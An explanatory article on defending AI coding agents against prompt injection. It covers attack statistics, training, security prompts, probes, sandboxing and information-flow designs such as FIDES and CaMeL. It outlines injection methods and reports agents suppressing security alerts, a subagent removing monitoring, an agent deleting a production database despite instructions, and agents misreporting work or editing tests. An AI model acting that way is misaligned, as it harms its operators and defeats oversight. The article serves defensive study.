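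The bound should be based on scenarios rather than attempts, because attempts within a scenario are clearly not independent. Without the safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on, and they came from only 11 scenarios. Ten failures on one web page are therefore much weaker evidence than one failure on each of ten pages. Each scenario had 10 attempts, so treating all 1,290 failures as independent would wrongly lower the bound to 0.23%. The same caution applies to the commissioned test in which all 720 injection attempts failed.

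The 2.3% accounts only for chance in which scenarios were drawn from the same pool, with the same attackers and 10 attempts each. It doesn't account for kinds of attack that the testers didn't think of. An independent researcher reported a high success rate, in a small sample, against a configuration that had scored 0% in a commissioned test. Both results can be accurate if the two tests used different attacks.

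### Where "over 85%" comes from

Maloyan and Namiot state in their review that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best current defences. This may seem to conflict with the figure of 0.56% for Opus 5.

The 85% figure has problems. Maloyan and Namiot's review attributes its table of defences to Nasr and colleagues, but the two papers disagree. The review says adaptive attacks succeed 89% of the time against PIGuard, where the original reports 71%, and 78% of the time against Google's Model Armor, where the original reports more than 90%. Two of the six defences in the table, TaskTracker and an instruction detector, aren't among the 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested. Only three of the table's six rates are above 85%.

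The review also gives the same number for a separate benchmark of attacks through MCP, but there it means that more than 85% of the attacks compromised at least one major platform. An attack counts as a success even if it works on only one product, so developers can't use this figure to estimate how likely their own assistant is to be compromised.

Still, the claim roughly matches what Nasr and colleagues found, since most of their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. That rate differs from 0.56% mainly because the two measurements used different units, systems and attackers.

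The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. In the coding test, attacks on Opus 4.8 without thinking succeeded in 17.44% of attempts but in 95% of scenarios. The scenario-level rate is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying until something works would achieve. For Opus 5, that rate was 13 of 40, or 32.5%.

The systems also differ. Nasr and colleagues attacked add-on defences and specially trained models from 2025 and earlier, while Opus 5 is a mid-2026 model that resists many attacks without add-on defences. Some of the fall from over 90% to 32.5% is probably real progress. The 32.5% comes from only 40 scenarios, so the true rate for scenarios like these could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%.

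It is harder to say how much of the difference is due to the attacker. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the system they were trying to break, whereas Shade had never been trained on Opus 5 in the coding scenarios. An attacker trained on Opus 5 would presumably succeed in more than 13 of those scenarios. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up the bug bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

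## Training, instructions and filters as defences

The success rates for Opus 5 without extra safeguards measured the model's own resistance to attack. A model's developer can improve that resistance through training. Whoever runs the agent can add security instructions to its context or filter each tool result before it reaches the model. All three defences are meant to stop the agent from misusing its powers, without reducing those powers.

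### Teaching a model whom to obey

A harness labels each message with a role, but the model must be trained to use those labels. Developers train it to rank instructions by source using conversations in which two sources conflict. One conversation might contain a request to fix a bug, a tool result with a planted command to upload a file, and a target answer that ignores the command. Training makes that answer more likely. The model also needs examples in which outside text is useful, such as genuine build steps in a README, or it may learn to ignore all outside text.

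Adversarial training uses attacks chosen because they beat the current model. Ideally, the developer would find the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over a in A of L(θ, r, a) ]

where L measures how far the model strays from its required behaviour when an attacker adds material a to request r. This is the earlier robustness formula with a training step around it. But A contains everything the attacker could write, so nobody can search all of it. Developers train on the attacks they have found and hope that the model generalises to the rest.

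Training a model to resist prompt injection can work poorly. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always succeeded against MetaSecAlign, which was trained this way. Newer models do better. Opus 5, for example, resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.8 in the same coding scenarios, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

Training can also make a model too cautious. Anthropic tested how its models respond in Claude Code to malicious requests and to legitimate security work, such as scanning a network. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests but helped with only 91.55% of the legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests (89.00%) but helped with 99.82% of the legitimate ones. Opus 4.8 also helped with 99.82% of the legitimate requests, so Opus 5 is much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 but no less helpful with legitimate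 security work. These requests came from users, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle planted text.

### Fine-tuning on altered requests

A team with access to a model's parameters can fine-tune it for robustness itself. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tried this on small, older code models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They started with 30,087 programming requests and answers, and altered the requests in nine ways:

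- **Characters:** random typos, swapped letters and changed capitals.
- **Words:** added synonyms, substituted synonyms and changed word endings.
- **Sentences:** translation into another language and back, or a change to the past or future tense.

They varied the type, proportion and amount of altered data to produce 33 fine-tuned versions of each of six base models, or 198 in total. (Two of the six were the same CodeLlama model at different numerical precisions.) Their measure of robustness is relative degradation, the share of its original score that a model loses when the requests change:

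RD = (score on original requests − score on altered requests) / score on original requests

The table gives averages over the six models on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned on ordinary data | Fine-tuned on altered data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original requests solved | 26.1% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Altered requests solved | 6.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| Relative degradation | 78.2% | 12.8% | 8.2% |

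Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The base models had probably performed poorly because they had little training in following written requests. Training on altered data then reduced relative degradation by another 4.6 points but lowered performance on the original requests by one point.

Even that gain is smaller than it looks, because the share of altered requests solved rose only from 26.3% to 26.8%. Relative degradation also falls when a model gets worse at the original requests, which accounts for about three fifths of the extra reduction, based on the average scores. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the models, solved fewer altered requests after training on altered data (42.4%) than after training on ordinary data (45.2%).

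Liu and colleagues got the best balance when they altered 50–70% of the training requests. Doubling the data helped most models, but tripling it added little further improvement. Training on sentence-level changes produced no statistically significant gain, which is discouraging because an attacker is more likely to reword a request than to fill it with typos.

The experiment doesn't cover an adaptive attacker. The test used the same kinds of alteration as the training, and the researchers didn't choose them to defeat the model. The researchers also didn't change function and variable names, although the XOXO attack relies on changing them and still worked after similar retraining.

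Liu and colleagues measured only whether the code worked. Their method builds on SafeCoder, which mixes secure code with ordinary programming examples to preserve general ability, but they left out the secure code. SafeCoder is itself vulnerable to inverted security advice, which suggests that training on secure code alone is not enough. Liu and colleagues did not test whether training on both altered requests and secure code would produce code that stays secure under attack.

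### What a security prompt can do

Written instructions are much easier to change than a model. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes three kinds of text that developers add to a system prompt. Functional constraints limit the agent to its task, format constraints mark where outside input begins and ends, and defensive constraints tell the model to reject attempts to override its instructions.

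*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in agents, includes two defences based on instructions to the model. One puts the user's task in brackets, tells the agent to follow only the bracketed text, and repeats the reminder after every tool result. The other surrounds each tool result with markers that name its source, such as a file, and tells the model not to follow instructions from untrusted data.

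*Securing Multi-Agent Systems* (Roshan and Nagesh, 2026) measured the effect of giving about 500 tokens of security guidelines to every agent in a multi-agent coding assistant. In more than 150 single-message attack scenarios, the failure rate fell from 19.48% in an unprotected version to 2.60% with the guidelines. In 32 scenarios with several messages, it fell from 75.00% to 46.88%.

The single-message percentages are consistent with a drop from 30 failures to 4 in 154 scenarios, a reduction of 87%. The percentages for longer conversations are consistent with a drop from 24 failures to 15 in 32 scenarios, a reduction of 37.5%. With so few scenarios, the true failure rate for protected agents in such conversations could be anywhere from about 31% to 64%.

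This is a good result for 500 tokens, but attackers who continued the conversation still succeeded almost half the time, with more effort and more messages. When direct attacks failed, they presented the harmful request as part of the assistant's normal work. A security prompt can tell an agent not to leak a password, but it is much harder to describe every legitimate-looking task that would leak one.

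These attackers could respond to the agent, while someone who plants text in a bug report may get only one chance. The single-message result is therefore closer to the bug report case, but an attacker who rehearses on a copy of the assistant has the advantages of a longer conversation. Prompt Sandwiching, which also relies on a reminder, failed against nearly all adaptive attacks. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* finds that fixed security prompts are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and proposes a prompt whose form varies. The variation makes the prompt's markers harder to imitate, but it wouldn't stop a planted instruction that resembles part of the assistant's task.

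An agent can also misread its instructions when nobody is attacking it. Muller, a researcher at Belgium Campus iTversity, describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In one, an agent told not to send Slack messages took this to include automated security alerts, and directed another agent to suppress them. In the other, an agent told its subagent to preserve monitoring "as appropriate", and the subagent removed it. More explicit wording might have helped in both cases. However, Muller also cites a report that an agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in April, despite explicit instructions not to take destructive actions.

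OpenAI reports a much larger benefit from its own protections. Its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during security tests fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. That figure combines the effects of the prompt and the harness, so developers can't use it to work out how much protection the prompt alone provides.

### Rules for writing secure code

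Other instructions are meant to prevent ordinary insecure code. Secure Code Warrior's November 2026 announcement, *New SCW AI Trust Index findings show vague prompts are unreliable*, claims that curated security rules cut measured risk by up to 70%. The company had more than 30 models build over 15,000 applications, with and without rules.

The 70% figure is a maximum. On average, rules cut risk by 54.15% for the half of the models that were safest to begin with, but by only 34.05% for the riskier half, or about 44% overall. Choosing a different model can reduce risk as much as adding rules. Without rules, the cheap GPT 6 Luna had a mean risk score of 19.4, against 43.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. A 54% reduction would bring Opus 5.5 down to about 20, close to Luna's score without rules.

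Secure Code Warrior sells training in secure coding and tested its own rules alongside other people's, so it has an interest in the result. In its announcement, the company says it also compared how complete the applications were, but it gives no figures, so some of the reduction could come from applications that do less. A secure-and-functional rate would show whether this happened.

The company also says that vague instructions do little, but one general sentence clearly helped three of the four agents that Wu and colleagues retested. The tasks in that test centred on known vulnerabilities, where a reminder may help more than it does across a whole application.

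Secure Code Warrior's test had no attacker, so the 70% isn't comparable with Roshan and Nagesh's results. Rules stored in the repository are also vulnerable to attack, because anyone with commit rights may be able to weaken them. A team that relies on a rules file should review changes to it as carefully as changes to its login code.

### A proof about shared information

"Prompt hardening" can also mean removing or rewriting parts of a prompt before the model sees it. Tai (2026), in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, claims to prove limits on what such filters can achieve. Let A be a clean prompt after filtering, let B be an attacker's altered version after the same filtering, and let C be the correct solution. The entropy H(C) measures how uncertain the solution is before anyone sees a prompt, and the mutual information I(A;B) measures how much A and B reveal about each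 other. Then

I(A;B) ≥ H(C) − H(C|A) − H(C|B)

The last two terms are the uncertainty about the solution that remains after seeing each filtered prompt. If each prompt alone identifies the solution, both terms are zero, so A and B must share at least as much information as the solution contains. With eight equally likely solutions, for example, they must share at least three bits.

The proof takes only two steps. A standard property of entropy gives

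H(A,C) + H(B,C) ≥ H(C) + H(A,B,C)

Since H(A,B,C) is at least H(A,B), we can replace it with H(A,B), and rearranging the terms gives the bound. Tai then allows for errors by assuming that a simple program can still recover certain features of the task from the filtered prompts. These features are the types and signs of the answers in the prompt's examples. With the error tolerance Tai chose, the minimum shared information is 0.84 nats for HumanEval and 1.20 nats for a second set of Python problems. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

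The bound applies to filters that always give the same output for the same input and that keep the task recoverable from both prompts. A companion result about the model's outputs also assumes that the model generates each answer independently, which excludes agents with persistent memory or tool state.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish a limit on security. A perfect filter would remove everything the attacker had added. Prompts A and B would then be identical and share as much information as possible, so high shared information can mean that the filter worked. Tai acknowledges that the measure combines harmless task information with traces of the attack, and runs a separate test for the traces.

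In that test, a classifier tried to identify the kind of alteration from the difference between the model's internal representations of the two filtered prompts. Without a filter, its accuracy averaged 79% across the kinds of alteration, against 25% by chance. Removing comments lowered this to 39%, and CodeLlama still solved 36% of the problems. This filter removed much of the attacker's influence from the prompt with no measured drop in performance, though Tai didn't test whether it made attacks less successful.

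More aggressive filters lowered scores much more. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 84% to 50% when the filter kept only the first sentence of each description, and to 31% when it kept only the function's name and inputs.

Across four models, Tai found 28 combinations of filter and model that preserved the functional test score, but none passed the full audit. The audit required shared information to fall, so even a perfect filter would have failed. Tai is right that a good score on functional tests can't show that a filter is secure, because a filter that does nothing would also pass. The proof sets no limit on added security instructions like Roshan and Nagesh's, which Tai didn't test.

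### Checking tool results before the model acts

A coding agent's filter usually has to check tool results, because most planted text arrives in them. *INFUSE* includes two approaches: a separate guard model, such as Llama Guard or Qwen Guard, judges each result, or a model rewrites the result as neutral facts, so that a command becomes a statement or disappears. Rewriting suits a web article better than source code, where changing one character can break the program.

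The main drawback of filters is false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless results, an agent that reads 100 of them during a task has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attacks are so rare that they would make up a tiny share of the alarms. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, a million random pages would include about 8 injected pages and produce about 10,000 false alarms. People who get that many warnings will soon approve the flagged results without looking. Each check also takes time and computing power.

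Attackers can adapt by making each piece of text look harmless. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* describes attacks that split a harmful instruction among a README, code comments and configuration files, which the agent puts together over several steps. A filter that checks one result at a time may miss the attack. If the attacker plants an insecure code example instead of an instruction, the filter has to recognise the vulnerability, which is much harder than recognising a command.

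A probe checks for attacks by reading the model's internal activity. It is usually a small classifier, like the ones Ye and colleagues used to study roles, so it takes less compute to run than a second language model. In Anthropic's coding test, turning on probes reduced the success rate of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40.

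Across 8,000 attempts, this is a drop from about 45 successes to 14. If the 45 had been spread evenly over the 13 scenarios and the probes had been equally likely to block each one, about 10 scenarios would still have been broken. The number of broken scenarios fell much further, which suggests that the probes protected some scenarios almost completely and others very little, although an uneven spread of successes could also explain part of the drop.

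For Mythos 5, the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40 with probes on. The increase could easily be due to chance, and the automated attacker may also have found different attacks in the two runs. It isn't evidence that probes made the model weaker, since a filter that only blocks attacks can't make a model more willing to obey them. But the probes gave Mythos 5 no visible protection at the scenario level, so a developer can't assume that the same safeguard will help two models equally, even when both come from the same company.

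### When layers multiply protection

A team can use all three defences at once, but the total protection depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks get past the model and 100 get past a filter. If the failures are independent, about one attack will get past both. If the filter misses the same 10 attacks that get past the model, all 10 will still succeed.

More generally, let f(a) be the chance that attack a gets past the model, and let g(a) be the chance that it gets past the filter. If the only link between the two is the attack itself, the average chance of getting past both is

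E[ f(a) g(a) ] = E[ f(a) ] E[ g(a) ] + Cov(f, g)

The covariance is positive when the attacks that fool the model also tend to fool the filter. In that case, multiplying the two average failure rates underestimates how often an attack gets past both, because the product leaves out the covariance.

These defences are likely to fail on the same attacks. An instruction disguised as routine work may resemble nothing in the training examples, break no rule in the security prompt and contain nothing that a guard model would flag. A probe reads the model's internal activity, so it may share the model's weaknesses more directly. For example, text that the model mistakes for its user's words could fool the probe too.

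An adaptive attacker makes this worse by searching for the text that maximises f(a)g(a). A pair of defences that stops 99.9% of random attacks does not help against an attacker who finds one of the remaining 0.1% and can reuse it.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 and the probes together, so the result already accounts for attacks that beat both. About a third of the attacks that would have beaten the model alone still got through (0.18/0.56). A filter's miss rate on a general set of attacks doesn't show how much protection the filter adds to the model's own. To measure that, the developer should test the filter on attacks that have already beaten the model, then let an attacker adapt to the combination.

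Adding more agents doesn't guarantee independent layers of defence either. In the Slack incident, the second agent had recognised that suppressing the alerts was unsafe, but the first directed it to do so anyway. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* studied 13 ways of organising agents in browser, desktop and coding tasks, and warns that the way agents coordinate can create vulnerabilities even when each agent is robust on its own. A limit on network access is more likely to fail independently of the model, because text that persuades the model can't change a firewall's rules unless the agent has permission to change them.

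## Limiting the agent's access and checking its code

Engineers who expect the model to be fooled sometimes limit the agent through its harness, the operating system and the credentials it can use. A firewall rule, for example, still applies when the model is fooled by a bug report. Engineers also check the code the agent writes, because an agent can stay within every limit and still write an unsafe query.

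### Containing the bug fix

To fix the crashing search page, the agent has to read and edit one project, run its tests, look up documentation and perhaps install a package. It doesn't need the developer's other projects or the key that publishes releases. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. For the bug fix, it leads to four limits:

| Limit | In the bug-fix task | Harm it removes | What an attacker can still do |
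| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File isolation | The agent can open only the project's folder and the system files it needs | Theft of keys stored elsewhere on the machine, and changes to the developer's start-up files | Read secrets kept inside the project, or change its code |
| Network isolation | The agent can reach only the package registry and a documentation site | Sending code to the attacker's server or downloading malware from it | Leak data through a permitted address |
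| Short-lived credential with few rights | The agent can push to one branch for an hour | Publishing a release, or using a stolen token next week | Damage that branch within the hour |
| No secrets in jobs that read public text | An automated job sorts the bug report without holding any credentials | Theft of a publishing credential through an issue | Cause a wrong label |

File isolation and network isolation depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduces a sandbox for Claude Code, points out that an agent with no network limits could send out the developer's SSH keys, while one with no file limits could easily escape the sandbox and reach the network.

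A sandbox also restricts only the programs that run inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands leaves the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) running directly on the developer's machine. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine puts these inside the sandbox too. According to the same documentation, any permitted network access can leak whatever the agent can read. In the attack on Google's Antigravity editor, the stolen credentials left through a site on the default list of permitted addresses, so a team should cut such a list down to the addresses its project uses.

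Short-lived credentials help most against an attacker who waits before using them. If Cline's npm token had expired after an hour, it would have been useless by the time someone published the bad release. An attacker who acts at once can still use a token during that hour, so the token also needs narrow permissions. It is safer if the agent never holds the token. A small program outside the sandbox can receive each push, check that it goes to the right branch, and add the credential.

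The last limit is hard to apply because a job that runs a coding agent needs a secret key to call the model, and the researchers who attacked Anthropic's repository stole one of these keys. Again, a program outside the job can hold the key instead. The job must also not share a cache with jobs that hold credentials, or an attacker can move from the agent's job to those jobs, as happened at Cline.

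### Different permissions for different agents

A sandbox around the whole task has to allow everything that any part of the task needs. In the signing-key attack, the agent needed permission to edit source files, so such a sandbox could not block the edit that planted the attacker's key.

Bouras and colleagues built a harness called CapScope to deal with this. Before the agent reads any file, a model sees only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which paths and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed set of permissions, D. One agent then divides the work among three others: a runner that runs the tests, a patcher that edits the code and a verifier that runs the tests again. If the first agent requests a set of permissions R for one of them, the harness grants

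{ r in R : some permission in D covers r }

and checks every later tool call against that agent's own set. Planted text may influence R, but it can't add anything to D. The runner reads the poisoned test output but has no permission to edit source files.

Bouras and colleagues gave agents five small Python bugs to fix and planted instructions in five places, including the README, source comments and test output. They ran each combination three times under four sets of permissions.

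| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Bug fixed | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limits | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One set for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| A separate set for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions had almost no effect because the planted actions were ordinary project tasks, such as running one of the project's scripts. With separate permissions, the model still tried to carry out the planted action in 34 runs, nearly half the total, but did no damage in most of them.

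Three of the 15 attacks through AGENTS.md, the instruction file, succeeded, and none of the 60 attacks through the other four places did. The agent that grants permissions normally reads AGENTS.md, so text planted there can probably cause it to grant too much access. A team that uses this design should protect the instruction file first.

The model seems to have spent much of the extra time retrying the planted action after the harness refused it, which it did in 27 of the 34 runs. Of the seven failed repairs, only two failed because the permissions were too narrow. Another three had passing tests but ran out of time.

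The experiment used one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and very small bugs. Moving a project to a new version of a library might touch hundreds of files, and a model given only file names would struggle to predict which ones. CapScope also can't control what an allowed command does once it starts. Malicious project code could run during the tests, so Bouras and colleagues say a sandbox is still necessary.

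### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Information-flow control keeps track of where each piece of data came from and restricts actions accordingly. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system of this kind from Microsoft called FIDES. It labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything made from both is untrusted:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U

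The model's context gets the combined label of everything in it. Ordinary code can then enforce a rule such as "push only from a trusted context". Another label lists who may read the data. If one file is open to Ann, Bob and Cem, and another to Bob, Cem and Dee, text based on both may go only to Bob and Cem. An agent that has read a private repository therefore can't post about it in a public issue, which breaks the lethal trifecta without cutting off the agent's network access.

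Applied directly, these rules would stop the bug fix almost immediately, because reading the bug report makes the agent's context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name, and it can pass the variable to a tool or to a quarantined model, which processes the text but has no tools. For example, the planning model can use the quarantined model to check whether the report describes a crash, and limit the output to "yes" or "no". This limit prevents an attacker from putting an instruction in the answer, although the attacker can still make the answer wrong.

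Google DeepMind's CaMeL is stricter than FIDES, in which the planning model may choose to read a variable in full and accept tighter limits afterwards. In CaMeL, a planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before anything reads outside text, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return.

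Both systems use designs from a set of six recommended in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Design | How it works | What outside text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
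| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads without tools | Corrupt the values that the planner passes on unseen |
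| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Corrupt the values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes text that later steps don't need | Influence the steps before its removal |

### What the guarantees cost

Most measurements of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of injection attacks. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuinely successful attacks on an unprotected agent and none on FIDES with its rules switched on. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads during the task.

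| Setting | Unprotected agent | Same agent with rules | FIDES with rules | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 44% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 43% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. The completion rate fell by 46 percentage points in both banking and Slack, where many tasks depend on what the agent reads, but by only 16 points in office work. Part of the loss occurs because the model handles variables poorly. Using OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

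CaMeL's effect on task completion and token use varies a great deal with the model and the set-up. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a smaller loss with GPT-4o-mini, where task completion fell from 48.3% to 35.4% and token use rose about sevenfold. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured less than three times the tokens for the median task. *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, measured 93,700 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without a defence, and 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. All four papers compare CaMeL with their own defences, so the researchers had little reason to optimise CaMeL's performance.

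A defence can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes by more when an attack is under way. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a system that holds back suspicious actions. With no attack, the system completed 51.7% of open-ended tasks, close to the unprotected agent's 53.3%. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, against 55.5% for the unprotected agent, while attacks on it succeeded 1.7% of the time. An attacker can therefore stop such a system from finishing tasks even without being able to steal anything from it.

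Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the people behind FIDES, argue that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair because it assumes that a person approves every risky action the unprotected agent takes but gives the protected agent no help. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals allowed, an ordinary agent that needs permission for every risky action completed 24.3% of tasks. FIDES completed 50.1%, and the team's newer system, Prudentia, which gives the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning, completed 59.1%. The argument is a good one for products that do ask for approval, but it is weaker for coding agents run with approval switched off, because their developers are giving up security instead of time.

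The guarantee is also narrower than "no attack succeeded" implies. FIDES and CaMeL both trust tool descriptions, so neither protects against a poisoned one. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and colleagues (2026) point out that information-flow systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that a reviewer has to examine those exceptions. When *A2M* (2026) tested a control based on FIDES with one model, three types of attack through tools still succeeded 11–23% of the time.

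### Coding tasks that fit badly

AgentDojo has no coding tasks, so the drop from 84% to 50% doesn't measure how much performance a coding assistant would lose with FIDES. The loss would probably be larger for debugging. The agent repeatedly runs the tests, reads an error and decides which file to open, so nearly every step depends on text that the system would label untrusted. Setting up an unfamiliar project has the same problem, because the required commands are in the README.

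The closest measurement comes from agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its whole plan before seeing the screen, with a branch for everything that might appear there. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Attackers could no longer add actions, but they could still steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. A plan for debugging would need even more branches, because the possible causes of a failing test far outnumber the pop-ups that can appear on a desktop.

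The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for coding agents uses a quarantined model to read outside code and documentation. That model passes on only a formal description of the functions, with each name limited to, say, 30 characters. This would work for calling a new library, but it would be little use for the search-page bug, because the useful part of a bug report is the user's account of what went wrong.

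Sorting issues fits these designs much better. The quarantined model can read the issue and return one label from a fixed list, and ordinary code can apply the label. Cline's job also wrote a reply to each issue, so to use such a design, the company would have had to give up free-text replies or have a person check them.

The repository is also hard to label. If its files count as untrusted, the agent can do very little after opening one, but if they count as trusted, so does a variable name changed by a malicious contributor. A team could label files by who last changed them, but an open project accepts changes from strangers every week, so most files would soon contain both trusted and untrusted text.

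### Asking a person first

Many harnesses handle the remaining risk by asking the developer to approve actions. GitHub Copilot's chat in VS Code, for example, reads files freely but asks before most other actions. This works poorly when there are many requests. Anthropic says people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving, a problem it calls approval fatigue. Its documentation uses this to argue for its own sandbox, but its study of paid testers also supports the claim, since most of them let a clearly dangerous command through. Researchers have also shown that approval dialogs in several coding assistants can misrepresent what the user is approving, as IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* reports.

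Information-flow rules can reduce the number of approval requests, since the harness needs approval only when an action breaks a rule. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed, the same agent with the rules needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. All three completed similar shares of the tasks.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten things to do, the user answers one question instead of ten. This is risky for coding. The developer in the 0DIN demonstration would have seen an ordinary setup guide and would probably have vouched for it. The harmful command would then have counted as trusted.

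Replacing the person with an automatic check removes the fatigue, but the check also makes mistakes. Johann Rehberger says that his attack on Claude Code's automatic approval works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the automatic check blocked the attempt. Rehberger concludes that unattended agents should run in a sandbox, without access to home folders, SSH keys or cloud credentials. Willison, who discusses the attack, agrees.

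Requiring a developer's approval is more useful for the few steps that are hard to undo, such as merging a change, publishing a release or adding an address to the permitted list. If only two such requests arrive a day, the developer can read both.

### Checking the change

The agent's patch also needs to be checked. Code is easier to inspect than most of what agents produce, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. Version control shows which lines changed, tests describe part of what the program should do, and a team can often undo a bad change. The agent's summary is a poor substitute for inspecting the code. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, documents cases of agents misreporting their work.

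For the search page, a functional test repeats the search that used to crash. A security test submits a search term containing database syntax and checks that the page treats it as ordinary text. A team needs both kinds of test, since Kimi K3's archive service passed all its functional tests and failed every security test. Because editing a failing test is the easiest way to make it pass, the agent shouldn't be able to change the tests unnoticed.

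Static analysers look for known patterns, which differ between tools, so running several finds more flaws but also raises more false alarms. Even then, they can all miss the same flaw. In *Insecure by design*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-generated code can contain a known vulnerability in an unusual form, which tools built around human coding habits may not detect. A clean scan also doesn't show whether the code works, which is why one analyser's security rate was 7 to 21 times the share of programs that passed their tests.

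Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It can find a strange search term that nobody would think to test, and it is good at finding memory errors, which often cause crashes. A page that shows one customer another customer's orders doesn't crash, so a fuzzer needs a rule for recognizing that flaw. For example, the team can put a marked record in a second customer's account and count any search that returns the mark as a failure. In Wu and colleagues' tests, frontier agents did far worse on information exposure than on memory safety, so their code most needs checking for the kind of flaw that ordinary fuzzing is worst at finding.

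A person should decide whether to add a new package, because a lockfile can't show that the first version is safe. A lockfile records the exact version of each package and a hash, a short value calculated from the package's contents, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. This catches a substituted package, but if an attacker has registered a name that the model invented, the lockfile will pin the attacker's package like any other.

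A waiting period helps against bad releases of packages a project already uses. The bad Cline release was available for about eight hours, so a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept it out. The rule works only because other people install new versions sooner and notice the problem. It also delays urgent security fixes, so teams that adopt it need a quick way to make exceptions.

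Finally, a team needs a record of each change an agent makes, including the model version, the request and the outside sources the agent read. The team can then find the code to recheck if it learns that a model was poisoned, or look for the web page or file behind a planted flaw. The harness should write this record, since agents misreport their work and a co-author line in a commit is easy to lose. Most such traces are missing from OpenClaw, for example.

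### What reviewers catch

Teams rely on human review more than any other check, but the evidence that it works is discouraging. Glas and colleagues cite interviews in which developers were confident they could catch security flaws in AI-written code, but their performance did not match their confidence. They add that assistants can produce code faster than reviewers can read it, and that many organisations haven't decided who is responsible for reviewing it. *The Quiet Contributions* reports that acceptance rates for pull requests did not depend on their effect on vulnerabilities.

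AI reviewers don't get tired, but they can miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. GPT-4o, for example, rated PromSec's crashing function secure. An AI reviewer also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can hijack it like any other agent, even if it can only give advice. Still, the security reminder helped most of Wu and colleagues' agents, which suggests that a model told to look for flaws would probably find some in its own first draft.

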